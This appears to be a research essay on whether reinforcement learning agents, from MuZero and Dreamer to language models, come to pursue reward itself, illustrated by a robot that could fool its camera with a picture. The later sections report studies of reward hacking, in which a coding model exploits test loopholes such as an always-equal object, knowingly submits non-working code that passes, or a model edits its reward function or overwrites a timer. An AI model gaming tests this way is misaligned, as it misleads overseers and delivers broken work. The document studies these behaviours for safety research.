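Many agents store past experience and train on it repeatedly, which is called replay. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) reports that replay ratios of four or more training updates per environment step are now common in the best agents. With replay, the model-free robot can learn from one accidental success what would otherwise take repeated visits. Some versions also replay an experience more often when its result differed from the prediction, as *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so they would replay an unexpected run of rewards from a picture more often.

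This has limits. In *AltNet* (2025), raising the replay ratio from 1 to 8 improved SAC, a model-free agent, but a ratio of 32 made it substantially worse. BBF, the model-free Atari agent that *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* builds on, also performs best at a ratio of 8.

MuZero and Dreamer also use replay, and they get imagined experience from each real step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a learned model as a "data amplifier" and calls sample efficiency, or learning more from each real step, the main gain from model-based methods. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, adds that this requires the model's predictions to be good. In the single-game Atari tests of *ARROW* (2026), a baseline built on SAC seldom if ever reached the target score, while two agents with world models reached it on some games and struggled on others.

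Wan and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that comparisons on a single task mix the effect of planning with that of other improvements, such as better image representations, and that learning a policy directly isn't necessarily slower than learning a model and planning with it. A model-based robot would plausibly need fewer real steps to turn one success with the picture into a habit, but a model-free robot with a well-chosen replay ratio might not need many more.

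### When the reward changes

A better test of planning is whether an agent that learns something new in one place changes its behaviour everywhere else. If a robot learns, while standing next to the picture, that the picture gives reward, and it plans well, it should head for the picture from any room.

Wan and colleagues tested this ability in an environment with two goals. At first, one goal gives a reward of 4 and the other gives 2, so the agent learns to go to the first goal from almost everywhere. The first goal's reward then drops to 1, and the agent trains only in a small zone around that goal, which it can't leave until the episode ends. To pass, it must learn from this local experience to go to the second goal from the rest of the environment.

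DreamerV2 and its predecessor PlaNet failed the test, and Wan and colleagues cite earlier work in which MuZero failed a similar one. They suggest that MuZero failed partly because it updates values only for states it visits. A MuZero robot that had found the picture in the living room might therefore keep watering when it started in the kitchen. In a small grid world, a model-free method earned more after the change than two of three model-based methods. It kept going to the first goal and collecting a reward of 1, while those two model-based methods mostly moved back and forth.

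DreamerV2 failed to fully correct its reward predictor after the reward changed, whether or not it kept its old experience. When it kept all of it, its predicted reward for the first goal stayed above the new value of 1, because the replayed data still included the old reward. When the experimenters cleared its memory when the reward changed, it learned the correct reward for the first goal, but its predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong.

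The robot corrects the hallucinated reward in one trial because it has no earlier rewards from the picture in its memory. Correction can take much longer if the picture used to produce reward. Suppose the robot received reward from the picture for 1,000 steps, and the engineer then changed the reward program so that the picture no longer produces any. If the predictor averages the stored rewards for that state, it takes 216 unrewarded steps to bring the prediction below 0.82.

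Later methods do better. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), the agent discards old experience only from the part of the environment it is revisiting, and with this change both DreamerV2 and PlaNet passed the test. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports even faster adaptation. So the earlier failures don't rule out that planners can adapt. But *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cautions that evaluations of the Dreamer family haven't established that these agents keep revising their models as the environment changes.

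Some methods for adapting would not correct a working delusion. The agent in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026), which builds on DreamerV3, monitors its errors in predicting what happens next and discards old experience when it detects a change. A picture that stays up and behaves as predicted produces no such error. In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026), the agent keeps learning how its body and surroundings behave but freezes its reward predictor after initial training. Freezing would stop the predictor from learning that a new trick yields reward. But if the predictor had already learned to predict a false reward of 1 for the picture, it would keep doing so no matter how many times the robot tried the picture and received no reward.

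Adapting to physical changes also takes far more than one trial in practice. The model-based agent in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) needed about 10,000 steps to adjust to a single change in how its robot car drove, and about 40,000 to adjust from simulation to the real car. The paper leaves changes in reward to future work.

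A Dreamer agent may also retain knowledge of a trick it no longer uses. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3-type agents on a series of tasks while keeping all their past experience. The world model still distinguished rewarding from unrewarding situations in the old tasks almost perfectly, but the actor no longer performed those tasks. Training the actor to imitate imagined sequences scored by the world model restored a lost skill in all three runs, with no new contact with the environment, whereas further reinforcement learning in imagination restored it in none. Three runs is a small sample, and none of the tasks involved deceiving a sensor. If the result holds for such tricks, a robot that had stopped hanging the picture could start again without another accident or another real reward.

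## Does search make predicted reward the agent's goal?

The planner in the last worked example compared two plans and took the one with the higher score. MuZero's choices are more complicated because its search starts from the actions its policy prior favors, looks a limited number of steps ahead and uses a learned value function to estimate the rest of the score. People who agree on this still disagree about whether such a system has reward as its goal. Alex Turner thinks it mostly doesn't, and the writer Gwern Branwen thinks it does.

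### The argument over AlphaZero

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, so an agent that is rewarded for putting litter in a bin will probably end up wanting litter in bins. In a 2023 note, he limits this argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which make an action more likely when good rewards follow it.

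Turner still expects the lesson to hold for many planners. A footnote to the essay suggests that the key factor is how much of the computation comes from search at the moment of acting. In later discussions, he grants that a system optimises reward if most of its optimisation comes from explicit search on an explicit reward criterion, as in AIXI, but he denies that this describes AlphaZero as a whole. AlphaZero's search usually stops at positions that a neural network has to evaluate, and the network may have learned to favour something that only correlated with reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces. He adds that AlphaZero was still extremely good without its search.

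Gwern replies that tree search corrects such habits. A search that goes far enough reaches finished games, where the rules determine the winner, so errors in the network's estimates no longer affect the result. On this view, the network is a cache that stores the results of past searches so that later ones take less time, and adding a cache to a function doesn't change what the function computes. Gwern also points to how these programs play. They give up pieces or territory to make a win safer when they are ahead, and take big risks when they are behind, because their reward depends only on winning, not on the margin. Gwern also objects to treating planners as an exception to a general rule about reward, because people plan and Gwern expects the most capable AI systems to do so as well. In an answer to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Seth Herd similarly expects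 the systems whose safety matters most to pursue maximum reward even more than people do, unless their designers take great care to prevent it.

The programs' willingness to sacrifice pieces is good evidence that they don't pursue pieces for their own sake. But it can't show whether they pursue reward or winning itself, because winning is both the task and the only source of reward. The coin in CoinRun has the same ambiguity. Turner's list of things the network might have learned to favour includes winning, so he could accept everything Gwern reports about sacrifices without changing his position.

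The argument about finished games also weakens when the planner must learn its own model. AlphaZero uses the rules of Go to determine who won, whereas MuZero has only its learned dynamics function and reward predictor. More search therefore brings MuZero closer to the best plan according to those two functions, whether or not they are right. With unlimited search, the plant robot would pursue whatever its predictor had learned to respond to, whether that was the camera image or the plants. Gwern's argument is thus a good reason to expect MuZero to maximise *predicted* reward when it searches heavily, but that alone is not a reason to expect it to deceive its camera.

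Nor does a real search get anywhere near the point where errors wash out. An error in the value at the end of an l-step path enters the path's score with a weight of γˡ. An Atari search of 50 simulations can look at most 50 steps ahead. With a discount factor of 0.997, the weight at that depth is

0.997⁵⁰ ≈ 0.86

so even the deepest possible path keeps 86% of the error. Halving it would take a path of about 231 steps. New experience can still correct the value function between searches, as Gwern says, but model-free agents correct their value functions in the same way.

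### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, offers vocabulary that makes the dispute easier to state. A direct optimiser works out an answer from scratch each time it meets a problem. In situation s, it computes

a = the action with the highest score(s, a)

An amortised optimiser does its work in advance. It takes a collection of situations and good answers to them, and adjusts the parameters φ of a function f to reduce

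Σ error(f_φ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

After that, it acts on f_φ(s) without comparing alternatives. The name "amortized" comes from spreading a large initial computation over many later uses that each need little computation. The idea is older than the argument about reward. *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* describes it as learning to predict the solutions to similar problems that recur, and reports that it speeds up some calculations by many orders of magnitude.

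Tree search is direct optimisation, and a model-free policy is amortised optimisation. Millidge argues that the two respond differently to more computing power. With enough of it, a direct optimiser finds the best answer to its current problem, and its behaviour can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before. An amortised optimiser gets better at reproducing the pattern in its data, so its behaviour in a new situation depends on how well the learned function generalises. For example, a direct optimiser that comes across a print of wet plants for the first time may work out how to use it. An amortised one will probably carry on watering, because it will do whatever its training makes it do around unfamiliar flat objects.

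On reward, Millidge agrees partly with each of them. Much like Turner, he describes amortised agents as systems that repeat and generalise what led to reward, but he says that for direct optimisers reward is "very much the optimization target". In a later comment, he counts Monte Carlo tree search, the type of search that AlphaZero and MuZero use, among the algorithms that directly maximise reward. But he also treats AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, as a hybrid, in which a learned policy gives the search a good starting point and a learned value function lets it stop before the end of the game. He expects advanced systems to be hybrids that lean towards the amortised side, although he says he is very uncertain.

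Counting only the search an agent does when it acts misses part of what planning contributes in Dreamer. Dreamer's trained actor chooses actions without any search, so it raises no concern on Turner's criterion. But the actor was trained on trajectories simulated by a world model, partly in situations the agent had never been in. In those situations, a model-free policy could only generalise from what it had learned elsewhere, while Dreamer's actor may already have learned to pursue whatever its reward predictor scored highest.

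For MuZero the count is at least possible. Researchers can switch the search off and see what the agent loses.

### What MuZero loses without its search

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2021), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, did this on eight tasks. They used the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, the small maze game Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three simulated bodies that had to swing up, run or stand. The full agent used 10 simulations per move in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 in the other tasks.

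MuZero uses search to produce training targets, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions after training. The experimenters removed these uses in different combinations. They scored each variant on a scale where a randomly initialised policy gets 0% and the full agent gets 100%. Each figure is the median across the tasks, with ten training runs per task.

| What the agent used search for | Median score |
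|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a one-step lookahead for training targets | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search comes from using it during training, which raises the median score by about 44 points. Adding it at test time raises the median by another 10. In a separate comparison that left out Go, the full agent scored only 7.4 percentage points higher than agents that used no search when tested. More search didn't help much either. With 625 simulations per move, the median was 4.7 points lower than with the normal budget, which Hamrick and colleagues think may be because errors in the learned model build up along longer paths.

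Searching only two steps ahead was enough to train a reasonable policy, even in Sokoban and Go, where deep lookahead ought to matter most. The pattern also held when the experimenters trained MuZero's model to reconstruct observations, which made it slightly more accurate, so the pattern doesn't seem to be specific to models trained without reconstruction.

If Turner's criterion is how much an agent depends on search when it acts, most of these agents support his view. Search at test time was crucial in two of the tasks, however, and one was Go. This is a problem for Turner because the argument began with a program that plays Go. Gwern's picture of the network as a cache fits the other tasks fairly well, since the trained policy did nearly as well as the full agent because it had absorbed the results of earlier searches. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) describes this kind of learning,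 called expert iteration, and notes that it makes later searches better targeted. An agent can therefore owe most of its behaviour to searches for predicted reward but search very little when it acts.

Other agents from the same period also show that a learned model can be useful without much search. Muesli, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2021, learned a model similar to MuZero's and matched MuZero on Atari, but acted directly from its policy. Gumbel MuZero, from 2022, changed how search improves the policy and played Go well with as few as two or four simulations, according to He and colleagues.

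In *Learning-Guided Planning in Large Dynamic Action Spaces* (2026), search had to reach a minimum size before it measurably improved on the learned policy. The paper studies a mobile charger that chooses where to stop so that it can recharge several sensors at once. The policy proposes 32 of about 1,125 candidate stops for the search to examine. With 32 simulated transitions per decision, about one for each proposal, the search did no better than the policy alone. Survival differed by 0.0008, with a confidence interval that included zero. The search first became measurably better at 128 transitions, by 0.0128. These gains are small and come from a quite different kind of system, but they suggest that a planner that runs few simulations may behave almost exactly like its own policy.

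None of these experiments included a sensor that the agent could fool, and average reward is a poor guide to what an agent would do if it had one. Suppose the plant robot waters the same way with or without search, but when somebody has left a print on the table, it hangs the picture only if it searches. If that happens on one day in a hundred, search will hardly change the robot's average reward over the year, even though it determines what the robot does in the only situation where the two goals lead to different actions. The 7.4 points measure what search adds in situations that training covered. Hamrick and colleagues also tested Minipacman agents on unfamiliar mazes. With the learned model, search improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance fell sharply. Search with a perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes,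 but it never helped nearly as much as training directly on the new mazes.

### Why search helps when the model is poor

He and colleagues looked more closely at what the learned model contributes. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander, where it sets down a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They saved the agents at many points during training and compared the model's predictions with what really happened. For a sequence of actions, the error was

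| actual discounted reward − predicted discounted reward |

Prediction errors were close to zero over short stretches but grew steadily over longer ones, even when the agent followed the policy that had gathered its data. He and colleagues then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to choose it. Less likely sequences had larger errors, and this trend seemed to grow clearer with more training.

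Each model was also used to evaluate policies from other points in the same agent's training. Every model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage of training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about the better policies that came later. Searching deeper won't find a good policy if the model doesn't rate it as good.

This study measures error as an absolute difference, so it doesn't show whether the model rates unfamiliar actions too high or too low. The direction of the error would determine whether a planner ever tried the picture.

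Given all this, it is surprising that search helped these agents so much. Throughout training, in all three environments, the agents did substantially better when they searched than when they drew actions straight from the policy prior. Hamrick's gains may have been small partly because a policy that has finished learning leaves search little to improve, whereas He and colleagues also tested agents that were still learning. But search also benefits from two things besides the model's long-range predictions.

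A search of a few steps uses the model only where it is accurate, then relies on a value function, which is a learned estimate of everything that follows. To test the model without this estimate, He and colleagues replaced the value function with random play inside the model. Given enough simulations, searching with the policy prior still beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than a perfect model would have allowed. In Breakout it no longer beat the prior. The complete agents' gain in Breakout therefore probably depended on the value function, although random play is also a crude way to judge a position.

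The policy prior also helps. When He and colleagues replaced it with a uniform one, which gives every action the same probability, planning with the learned model partly worked in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole, they also measured the model's errors along the paths that each search explored, and these were smaller when the policy prior guided the search. The prior favours actions that the agent often takes, whose results the model has had a chance to learn.

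Hamrick and colleagues had found a related problem when they replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which examines all actions in turn and ignores the prior. Scores collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search. In Sokoban, which has five actions, a five-step search can try each action once and take the best, but this did substantially worse than following the prior without searching. The same thing happened with a perfect simulator, so the learned model couldn't have been the cause. The value function was unreliable for actions the agent rarely took, and breadth-first search considered those actions equally with the others.

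At the end of their paper, He and colleagues guess that MuZero's model may matter less for looking ahead than as a richer way for the network to represent values and policies, which is roughly what some model-free agents get from networks with planning-like structures built in. This guess fits Turner's view better than Gwern's.

### A restraint made of habit

For the plant robot, the prior makes the search less likely to consider a delusion the robot has not tried. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) identifies such a prior as the ingredient common to AlphaZero, MuZero and their successors. In 2020, Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues offered a theoretical interpretation of its role, in which the share of visits each action receives approximates the solution to a trade-off between high scores and a penalty for straying from the prior.

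MuZero's selection formula shows how strong the restraint is. As before, let watering have a steady rescaled score of 0.5 and let the first move towards the picture start at 0. The search will try that move at least once only if the prior gives it a probability of about

- 7.5% or more, with 50 simulations
- 1.5% or more, with 800 simulations
- 0.3% or more, with 10,000 simulations

A larger search budget therefore weakens the restraint, but slowly. Increasing the budget from 800 simulations to 10,000 takes more than twelve times the computation and lowers the threshold by a factor of five.

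One try is rarely enough, because putting up the picture takes three moves and brings no reward until it is up. At each move, the search has to compare the options again, using only the simulations that have reached that point. Suppose the prior gives each of the three moves 10%. In a search of 50 simulations, the robot first simulates picking up the print after about 30. The remaining 20 are too few for it to try the second move, even if all of them pass through the first. Unless the value function already assigns a high value to holding the print, the search will end before the reward predictor evaluates the result of all three moves.

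Training can narrow the search further because it fits the prior to the search's visit counts. An action that the search doesn't visit gets a lower prior next time, unless the random noise added in training leads the search to try it. If the prior for picking up the print falls from 2% to 0.5%, the search needs about 5,000 simulations before it first tries that action, up from about 480.

However, this restraint applies to anything unfamiliar, whether it is a trick or a better way of watering. It also protects only against discovering a trick by planning. Once the robot has learned to hang the picture, the prior will favor doing so.

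Weakening the prior loosens the restraint much faster than increasing the budget does. With five actions and a uniform prior, the search would try every first move within its first ten simulations. In today's MuZero agents this would mostly produce a worse robot, as the failed searches in Lunar Lander and Breakout suggest. The robot would act on many mistaken predictions along with any correct one about the picture. Designers therefore have a practical reason to keep the prior strong while the model and value function are poor away from familiar behaviour. In Cart Pole, searching without the prior worked far better with a perfect model than with the learned one. As learned models improve, designers who want a planner that finds new solutions will have more to gain from letting it search freely, which would also let it consider plans that use the picture.

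The prior can also come from outside the agent. *PriorZero* (2026) adds suggestions from a language model at the start of each search in text-based games such as Zork. Early in training, the search concentrated on fewer actions than that of UniZero, a comparable agent without the language model. Later it spread its visits more widely than UniZero's, so it was still comparing alternatives rather than just following the suggestions. In one recorded case, the language model strongly favoured going west while the agent's world model still favoured north.

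A prior of this kind breaks the link between what an agent has tried and what it is likely to consider, so the robot's inexperience with pictures would no longer protect the plants. A language model's training data presumably includes accounts of people fooling cameras with photographs. The model might suggest the print to a robot that has never held one, or it might give the idea almost no weight because it isn't what anyone means by looking after plants. Nobody seems to have measured which of these happens.

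## Can a policy trained without a model plan toward its reward signal?

Turner limits his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods. Gwern thinks it fails even there, because it describes the training algorithm rather than the trained network. REINFORCE, one of these methods, contains no model of the environment, but it can produce a network that models the environment and predicts reward if doing so would earn more reward and the network is large enough. Gwern compares this to evolution, which doesn't plan but produced people who plan how to win at Go.

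If this is right, a robot with no explicit model might work out the picture trick in much the same way as a robot with one.

### Two levers that swap

Gwern's example is a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. REINFORCE trains a small network that takes no input and outputs only the probability of pulling left, which soon approaches 1. If someone swaps the levers after training stops, the network keeps pulling left because nothing in it can respond to the change.

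Resuming the training helps only slowly. In the plainest form of REINFORCE, each update is

change in weights ∝ reward × (the direction that makes the last action more likely)

so a pull that earns 0 changes nothing. If the network pulls right 1% of the time, it makes 100 pulls on average before one of them teaches it anything.

Now suppose the same algorithm trains a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, and the network's inputs include its past rewards. The levers swap occasionally during training. After training, with its weights frozen, the network pulls the wrong lever a few times following a swap and then changes over. Gwern suggests it takes about five failures to outweigh the low prior probability of a swap.

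Some made-up numbers show where a figure like five could come from. Let the better lever pay 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. A failed pull is four times as likely if the levers have swapped as if they haven't, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four. If the odds start at 1 to 500, then after k failures in a row they are

odds = 4ᵏ / 500

or about 0.5 after four failures and 2 after five. Both levers are equally informative here, so the best policy switches after the fifth.

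Researchers have found networks that behave as if they perform this calculation. In memory-based meta-learning, an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) review this method and describe the resulting agents as behaving as if they had a probabilistic model. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues compared such agents with ideal Bayesian ones on prediction and bandit tasks. The two behaved alike, and their internal computations were similar enough for one to approximately simulate the other.

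In a reply to the forum post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a commenter is unimpressed by results of this kind, calling it extremely basic theory that any good policy must depend on what happened earlier when an agent can't see which lever is better. Gwern also concedes that a one-line rule could replace the recurrent network by repeating the last action if recent rewards are high enough and otherwise switching. That rule hardly seems to have goals. But Turner's own definition of a reward optimizer depends only on what an agent reliably chooses, so the rule's simplicity doesn't settle whether an agent following it is a reward optimizer.

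The bandit example can't answer the question either, because the whole task is to pull the lever that gives reward. The plant robot has a task apart from its reward. Suppose one robot trains in a single house, with only camera images as input. It may learn to keep the plants wet or to pursue the look of wet plants. Another robot trains in many houses and also receives its past rewards as input. In some houses the reward program reads the camera, in others it reads a soil probe, and in others the owner presses a button. Only the reward number means the same thing in every house, so the policy that gets the most reward is to try things and repeat whatever is rewarded.

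With its weights frozen, the robot trained in many houses could hang the picture once, receive a reward of 1 for several steps in a row, and leave the picture up. Over a 100-step episode, watering earns about 60, while hanging the picture takes three unrewarded steps and then earns 97. This robot resembles Cohen's agent that has to work out its goal in a series of unfamiliar video games. It can work out its goal without an explicit model, but its inputs must include the reward or something that reveals it.

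### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Unlike switching levers, Sokoban requires looking ahead. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on Sokoban with a model-free method. The network, called a DRC, has several layers that keep a grid-shaped memory of the board, and it runs those layers several times before each move. A version with three layers, run three times per move, solved 99% of test levels after a billion steps of training. An agent built to simulate future states solved 84%.

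The DRC also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when the experimenters made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour, so they could conclude that the network acted like a planner but couldn't tell whether it had a planning process inside it.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. One set of probes predicted, for every square, whether the agent would push a box off it and, if so, in which direction it would next do so. Another set predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better with the network's activations as input than with the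 raw board, so the network holds information about its own future moves that isn't obvious from the board.

The predictions for the whole board, taken together, look like a plan. They trace routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and when a route turns out to be blocked, the network replaces it. When the network was given five extra steps of computation, the predictions became more accurate from one internal run to the next.

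Bush and colleagues tested whether the plan affected behaviour by building levels with a short route and a long one, then editing the activations to favour the long one. When they edited the plan for the agent's own movements, the network solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited. When they edited the plan for box movements, it did so in 56% to 81% of cases. Edits of similar size in random directions worked in about 30% of cases for agent movements and 4% to 32% for box movements. During training, the plans became readable in the activations at about the time the network began to benefit from extra computation.

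These results are strong evidence that a model-free method can train a network to plan. They come mostly from one architecture and one game, although Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a small Pac-Man game and in a different kind of network playing Sokoban. The DRC's grid-shaped memory suits Sokoban unusually well, because each part of it corresponds to a square on the board. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

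### Targets or reward?

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the planning process through the weights of another DRC. They found that particular channels of its memory hold planned moves directly. For example, one channel is active where a box will go down, and another where it will go right. Erasing what 59 such channels had stored from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 remaining channels cut it by 10.5%.

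The plan grows one square at a time. Some weights start a path next to each box and each target, and others extend it in the same direction or around a corner. Walls produce negative activation, which travels back along the path and erases it, so a different route can replace it. When two routes compete for the same box, the more active one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the extension weights as part of a learned transition model because these weights encode where each move leads. They used their understanding of the mechanism to make a network trained on 10×10 boards solve a 40×40 level, by multiplying those weights by 1.4.

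Researchers could also examine how the network compares routes. Training subtracted 0.1 from the network's reward for each step, so a 20-step route earned 0.8 less than a 12-step one. That difference is substantial, since getting a box onto a target earns 1 in the reward scheme that Guez and colleagues describe. A planner that scored its routes by reward would rate the longer one lower, but activation in this network's path channels doesn't decline with the length of the route. The network usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a short path meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

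They call the network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 term for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. They also observe that the value it plans with differs from its training reward, though the difference is harmless in this case. Model-free training did produce a planner, as Gwern predicts, but the planner builds its routes toward targets and leaves out part of the reward, which is closer to what Turner would expect.

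The missing step cost is the best evidence so far about what such a network plans toward, but it leaves several questions open. In these experiments, putting boxes on targets is both the task and the main source of reward, as reaching the coin is in CoinRun. The board image also shows the whole world state, so the experiments can't distinguish planning toward a target from planning toward a picture of one. The DRC receives the board as input but not its reward, so it could hardly learn to respond to the reward value itself. A useful experiment would give the network its past rewards as an input and sometimes reward a box only on a square with no target. If the plans moved to that square while the weights stayed frozen, the network would be planning toward whatever is rewarded.

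MuZero would be less likely to leave out the step cost, because it scores paths with its own predictions of each reward. A planner with an explicit reward predictor therefore follows the details of the reward signal more closely than the DRC did after model-free training.

### Language models that learn what the tests accept

A language model can represent its evaluator without receiving reward as input, because its training text describes tests, graders and ways of cheating them. Developers usually train such models with policy-gradient methods, so they are model-free in Turner's usage. Gwern considers them model-based in practice, even before reinforcement learning.

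Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied what a model learns about its evaluator before it starts to cheat. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open model for writing programs, on about 3,200 programming problems. The reward was the fraction of tests a program passed in an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. To exploit them, a program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit early, or add a configuration file to the test suite. A complete suite, not used in the reward, measured whether the program solved the problem. The model saw only the problem statements, and nobody told it about the loopholes.

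Beigi and colleagues use the name PRIME for a capability with three parts:

- assessing whether a program solves the intended problem
- predicting whether the incomplete tests will accept it
- identifying how a program could pass those tests without solving the problem

Beigi and colleagues measured these parts in three ways. They had two other language models score the reasoning the model wrote while solving problems. At successive stages of training, they also asked the model direct questions about a fixed set of programs and had the same two models score its answers. Finally, they looked for directions in the model's activations that corresponded to each part.

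Going by the direct questions, the model began to assess correctness at around step 27, to predict what the tests would accept at step 47, and to identify loopholes at step 103. Sustained cheating began at about step 164. By the end, its programs passed 86% of the incomplete tests but only 12% of the complete ones, and about 65% of its answers exploited a loophole.

The model's reasoning also changed. When it considered programs that cheated, it called them correct in 82% of cases at step 40 and 14% at step 200. It acknowledged that they failed the task in 11% of cases at step 40 and 74% at step 200. In one late example, it wrote that its answer didn't sort the list but would pass the tests, then submitted it.

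The plant robot's reward predictor could confuse wet plants with an image of wet plants. The equivalents here are a program that works and one that only passes the tests. This model distinguishes the two, and often submits the one that only passes.

Larger models scored much higher on PRIME and cheated more often. The PRIME score is the fraction of known cheating programs for which the direct questions produced strong evidence of all three parts. A version with 1.5 billion parameters finished with a score of 0.10 and cheated in 8% of its answers. With 7 billion parameters the score was 0.62 and the cheating rate 48%, and with 14 billion they were 0.78 and 65%. In this setting, the threshold therefore lies between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Results from three sizes of one model family on one kind of task don't establish where it lies in other settings, although base models of 7 to 8 billion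 parameters from two other families gave similar results.

Beigi and colleagues also changed the reward partway through. When they closed two of the loopholes, the model moved to the one still open. Its answers to direct questions about that loophole had improved 12 to 17 steps before its behaviour changed. When they switched to the complete tests, cheating fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, and later to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. After they restored the faulty tests, sustained cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

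This differs from the recurrent network's change of levers because the language model's weights kept changing throughout, so ordinary training could have moved it to the remaining loophole whatever its goal was. The steady score under the complete tests also shows that PRIME measures what a model can work out about its evaluator, which may differ considerably from what the model pursues. Similarly, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score of the smaller models, 0.82, but cheated in only 48% of its answers.

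The direct questions are also leading, because they describe a limited evaluator and ask how a program might get past it. A good answer therefore doesn't prove that the model uses such reasoning when it writes programs. Removing the three activation directions provides better evidence. It cut cheating by 26 percentage points and barely changed programming accuracy (61% before and 59% after). It also led to more ordinary failures and fewer honest solutions that pass the faulty tests but only some of the complete ones, so the model seems to use its representation of the tests for honest work too.

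### Does cheating on tests mean pursuing reward?

Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, thinks a policy trained without a model usually doesn't plan toward its reward signal. In a later essay on cheating by language models, he separates specification gaming from reward optimization. A model games its specification when it passes a set of tests in an unintended way, for instance by hard-coding the answers. It optimizes reward when it increases the reward for its own sake, for instance by making its reward function always return the maximum. He regards nearly all the cheating observed so far as specification gaming.

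Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Anthropic researchers gradually nudged a version of Claude toward modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the function was obviously broken. The exact count matters little to his argument, since even ten times as many would be only about a quarter of one percent. The argument's relevance to later language models depends on how well one from 2024 represents them.

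Turner also warns against relying on what a model writes about its reasons. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how people write about AI, or pursuing reward as a means to something else. The sentence counts against his view only if the model pursues reward for its own sake.

Even so, he considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Language models learn from their training text that clever AI systems try to get reward, and may act out that description. He has also found these models easier to steer than he expected, so he thinks a developer could get one to prioritise reward by telling it to. His most important reason is that a language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen any tendency to pursue it from the beginning. He had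 previously assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, so that reinforcement would strengthen other motives first.

He still predicts that standard training won't produce a reward optimizer unless someone sets out to make one. He would accept that he was wrong if a published experiment showed a trained system both taking the reward in his forced-choice test more than 70% of the time, in varied situations, and interfering with the reward signal itself.

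Perhaps the best answer to Turner is in a comment on the forum version of the essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. The commenter asks how much of the pattern arises because coding rewards are pass or fail. If hard-coding the answers already earns the maximum reward of 1, rewriting the reward function can't earn more, so an agent that wanted only reward would hard-code the answers whenever that was easier. Turner should therefore expect to see most of the cheating he calls specification gaming whether or not the model pursues reward.

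His distinction is also hard to apply. The same discussion mentions a model that was asked to speed up a function and instead overwrote the timer so that it returned 0. In the study by Beigi and colleagues, an object that compares equal to anything interferes with a test in roughly the way the picture interferes with the camera. Both corrupt a measurement that the reward depends on, without changing the reward function. Under the definition of a sensor-directed goal used here, that interference matters as much as editing the reward value itself.

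However, this answer doesn't overcome the evidence from the 2024 experiment, where the model could have edited its reward function and almost never did. The results from Beigi and colleagues also don't meet Turner's condition, because their model never had to choose between a working program with no reward and a cheating program with full reward. On many problems it may not have been able to write a working program at all, since its programs never passed more than 49% of the complete tests on average.

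Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training might favour reward-seeking anyway, because pursuing reward is a single goal that works in every training task. Training therefore reinforces it in more situations than it reinforces any particular trick. The essay distinguishes reward-seeking from rote habits such as hard-coding answers to faulty tests, and its author considers reward-seeking far from certain.

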